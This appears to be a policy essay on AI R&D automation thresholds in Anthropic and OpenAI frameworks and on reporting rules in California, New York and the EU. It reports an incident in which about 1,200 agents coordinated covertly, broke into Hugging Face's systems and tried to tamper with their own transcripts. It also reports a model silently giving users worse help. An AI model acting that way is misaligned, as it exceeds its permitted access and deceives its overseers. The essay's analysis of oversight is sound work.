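Anthropic added an AI R&D threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. On February 10, 2026, the company said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and removed the lower level.

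Anthropic dropped a warning level just as models were approaching it, which looks bad. In exchange, it must now publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. But the old level would have given the public a simple signal that AI could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic concedes in its July policy that thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure might be sensible.

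Anthropic changed the wording again in April and July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress doesn't speed up because new ideas are getting harder to find. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of an intelligence explosion. It also means that AI could be doing nearly all the research, with people no longer able to check it properly, without meeting the acceleration test.

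### What the system cards conclude

A system card is the safety report a developer issues with a model. Until November, every Anthropic system card placed its model below the AI R&D threshold, but the evidence for this grew weaker as the models improved.

In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to explain why the model was better than the company's earlier trend predicted. It interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the company's admission that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. The interviews concerned help from older models, so they also could not show how much Mythos Preview would help develop the next one.

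Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and engineers. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer useful because models scored near the top, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low" and said the pace had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

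METR had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low. METR did not say the risk was high, but a reader who saw only the company's rating would have thought the case for low risk was much stronger than the outside reviewers did.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, again put the model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the company refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling based on those numbers. That seems right, although the same numbers suggest that a figure below 2 is more likely.

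The next day, Anthropic told investors in a second amendment to its S-1 that it had met the threshold. The first amendment had said only that this might happen "imminently". As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the second amendment based the finding on the company's overall progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The card and the filing can both be accurate, because the card is about one model, whereas the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling.

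Someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important conclusion. It is also unclear what that conclusion requires in practice. Under the policy, a heavily redacted risk report needs a full outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic found that it had met the threshold without saying that any existing model had crossed it. Read literally, the policy does not yet require the outside review. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, will show whether Anthropic reads the rule that way.

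A system card can also omit models that staff are using. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI R&D than the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic had a stronger model internally. METR thought it unlikely that even the early version could fully automate Anthropic's research, but was uncertain. According to Anthropic, the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research problems, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

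OpenAI's system cards have had less outside checking on self-improvement. According to the forum critique, two outside evaluators assessed GPT-5.5 for biological risk and three for cyber risk, but none for self-improvement. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days.

Those failures are evidence against full automation, but they don't show whether OpenAI has reached its lower level, High. The automated intern it announced in September sounds a lot like the engineering assistant in its definition of that level. OpenAI could reply that its agents still needed frequent help with much shorter tasks, and an outside evaluator could test that claim.

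### A danger level that is also a target

OpenAI's definition of its Critical level includes the words "recursively self improving". The company is therefore directing its research toward something that it classes, under its own rules, as dangerous enough to stop work. The goal and the rules are compatible, just as a chemical company can try to make an explosive and have strict rules for when it succeeds. A threshold sets which precautions must be ready when a company reaches a capability, and the company can accept that requirement while hoping to reach the capability soon.

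A developer with a written threshold for automated AI research cannot later claim that it did not foresee RSI or that it thought RSI was harmless. The threshold alone does not prove that a company wants RSI, but OpenAI's threshold shows that the company knew the goal was hazardous when it set its March 2028 target for an automated researcher. An automated researcher working under supervision might not reach the Critical level. If it did, OpenAI would also need to have safeguards in place by March 2028, and it has not yet specified them.

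According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic added safeguards against customers using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier models, citing the risk of speeding up AI development as a whole. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the safeguards at first made the model give worse help with such work without telling users, and that Anthropic changed this after sharp criticism. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff were using Claude to build frontier models. Anthropic may sincerely believe that it can develop these models more safely than others, but the restriction also hindered its competitors.

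### What the laws cover

Company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The laws adopted the idea of a published framework but not the thresholds for AI R&D.

| Law | Internal deployment | AI R&D automation | Who receives the reports | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | No required measures | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and reports on released models |
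| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California | No required measures | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Covered mainly for models on, or headed for, the market | Something to consider when assessing risk, with no required measures | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |

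California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring reports on RSI. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model used internally will escape oversight. They must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that has assessed the risks of its research agents must therefore summarise the results for state officials, but it does not have to report how much of its research those agents do.

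The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. This can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI's Hugging Face incident met that condition. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on cyber tests but coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Even if the law had clearly required a report, it would have gone to the state and not to the public, which will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

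New York's legislature passed a bill that was stricter than the final law. The governor negotiated amendments that made most of it match California's law, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the easiest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies under the act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists automating AI research among the relevant abilities. They send the AI Office a detailed report before they put a model on the European market, so they may never have to send one for a model they never sell.

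*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in how the American and European rules of 2025 treat internal deployment. One is uncertain scope. The AI Act's preamble, for example, makes an exception for a provider's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others. An agent that helps build the next Claude or GPT could fall inside or outside this exception, because customers never use the agent but may well use the model it helps build.

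Another gap is that regulators mostly look at a model when the developer releases it, while a model inside a company can gain new tools, permissions and training every week. The remaining gap Kwon and Casper identify is a lack of information, because officials cannot ask about a system they don't know exists. SB 53 reduces this problem by protecting some employees who report serious dangers, and Anthropic's policy requires the company to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff. Those employees may be the only people outside the leadership who can compare what the company does with what it tells the state.

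Anthropic's own policy requires more reporting on internal models than any of these laws do. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D than any it has already analysed. But Anthropic makes that determination itself, so if it were slow to notice an acceleration, the 30-day period would also start late.

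The companies have also separated their voluntary promises from their legal ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the Californian and European rules, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond those rules. The new document has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its scaling policy. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document is therefore easier to break, although the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

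### What a reporting rule could ask for

None of these rules results in data that would show how close a company is to RSI. Data on compute for AI-directed experiments and on gains from AI's ideas is missing, and Sarma and colleagues also found no systematic reporting of the share of research that AI does. Anthropic and OpenAI have published partial information on that share and on AI's ideas, but each chose its own method. Google's public description is vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote the company as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

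OpenAI wants public tracking of RSI to be compulsory but has not proposed which figures companies would have to publish. That choice would determine how useful the rule would be. Agent-hours would be easy to report but would reveal little. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, along with improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which would show whether the extra work was making models better.

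Spending would be a useful addition because it is recorded in a company's accounts, which makes it harder to embellish than a staff survey. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on research staff and $25 million on running research agents, so that agents make up 20% of its spending on research labour. If it spends $100 million on each the following year, the share rises to 50%. The share can still mislead, because it would fall if agents became cheaper while doing the same work. A regulator would therefore need to know the amount of work agents do as well as its price.

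A developer could also report indicators of control, such as how its researchers divide their time, what its agents may do without approval, how many serious faults get past review, and how often an agent tries to evade monitoring. Chan and colleagues would also include companies' procedures for giving research agents wider access and their use of those agents in high-stakes decisions. If agents quickly took on a larger share of the work while people spent fewer hours checking it, that would be a warning even if the models' abilities were improving no faster than before.

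A regulator could also compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up other research. This would test the reason developers most often give for automating research, that it will help them solve alignment in time.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies can fairly object that detailed reports would expose trade secrets. But most of these indicators are totals, which OpenAI and Anthropic have shown they can publish without giving away their methods. More revealing figures, such as which kinds of research gained most from AI, could go only to auditors or a few officials. The public would then have to trust those people rather than the company, which it has to trust now.

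Security is a more serious problem. Every capable intelligence service would target a government office that held frontier developers' research data, and even a single figure for the pace of research might encourage rivals to speed up. Regulators could reduce these risks by inspecting the most sensitive records at the company and publishing approximate figures after a delay. If the pace of AI progress were doubling, a long delay would defeat the purpose of reporting, so officials would need the figures promptly even if the public got them later.

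Companies would also learn to skew their numbers upward for investors and downward for a regulator who could order them to slow down. Reporting several measures would help, because a company would have to distort its accounts, logs and test scores consistently. Giving auditors the raw records would also help, because they could recalculate the figures themselves.

Finally, critics worry that such rules favour incumbents, who can afford compliance departments. SB 53 largely addresses this with a revenue test that exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. But revenue is a poor test for RSI, because start-ups such as Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop exist to automate AI research and could make real progress toward it long before they earned $500 million a year. A rule based on how much compute a company uses for AI-run research would cover them once their experiments became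 large, without burdening small firms that only sell applications built on someone else's model.
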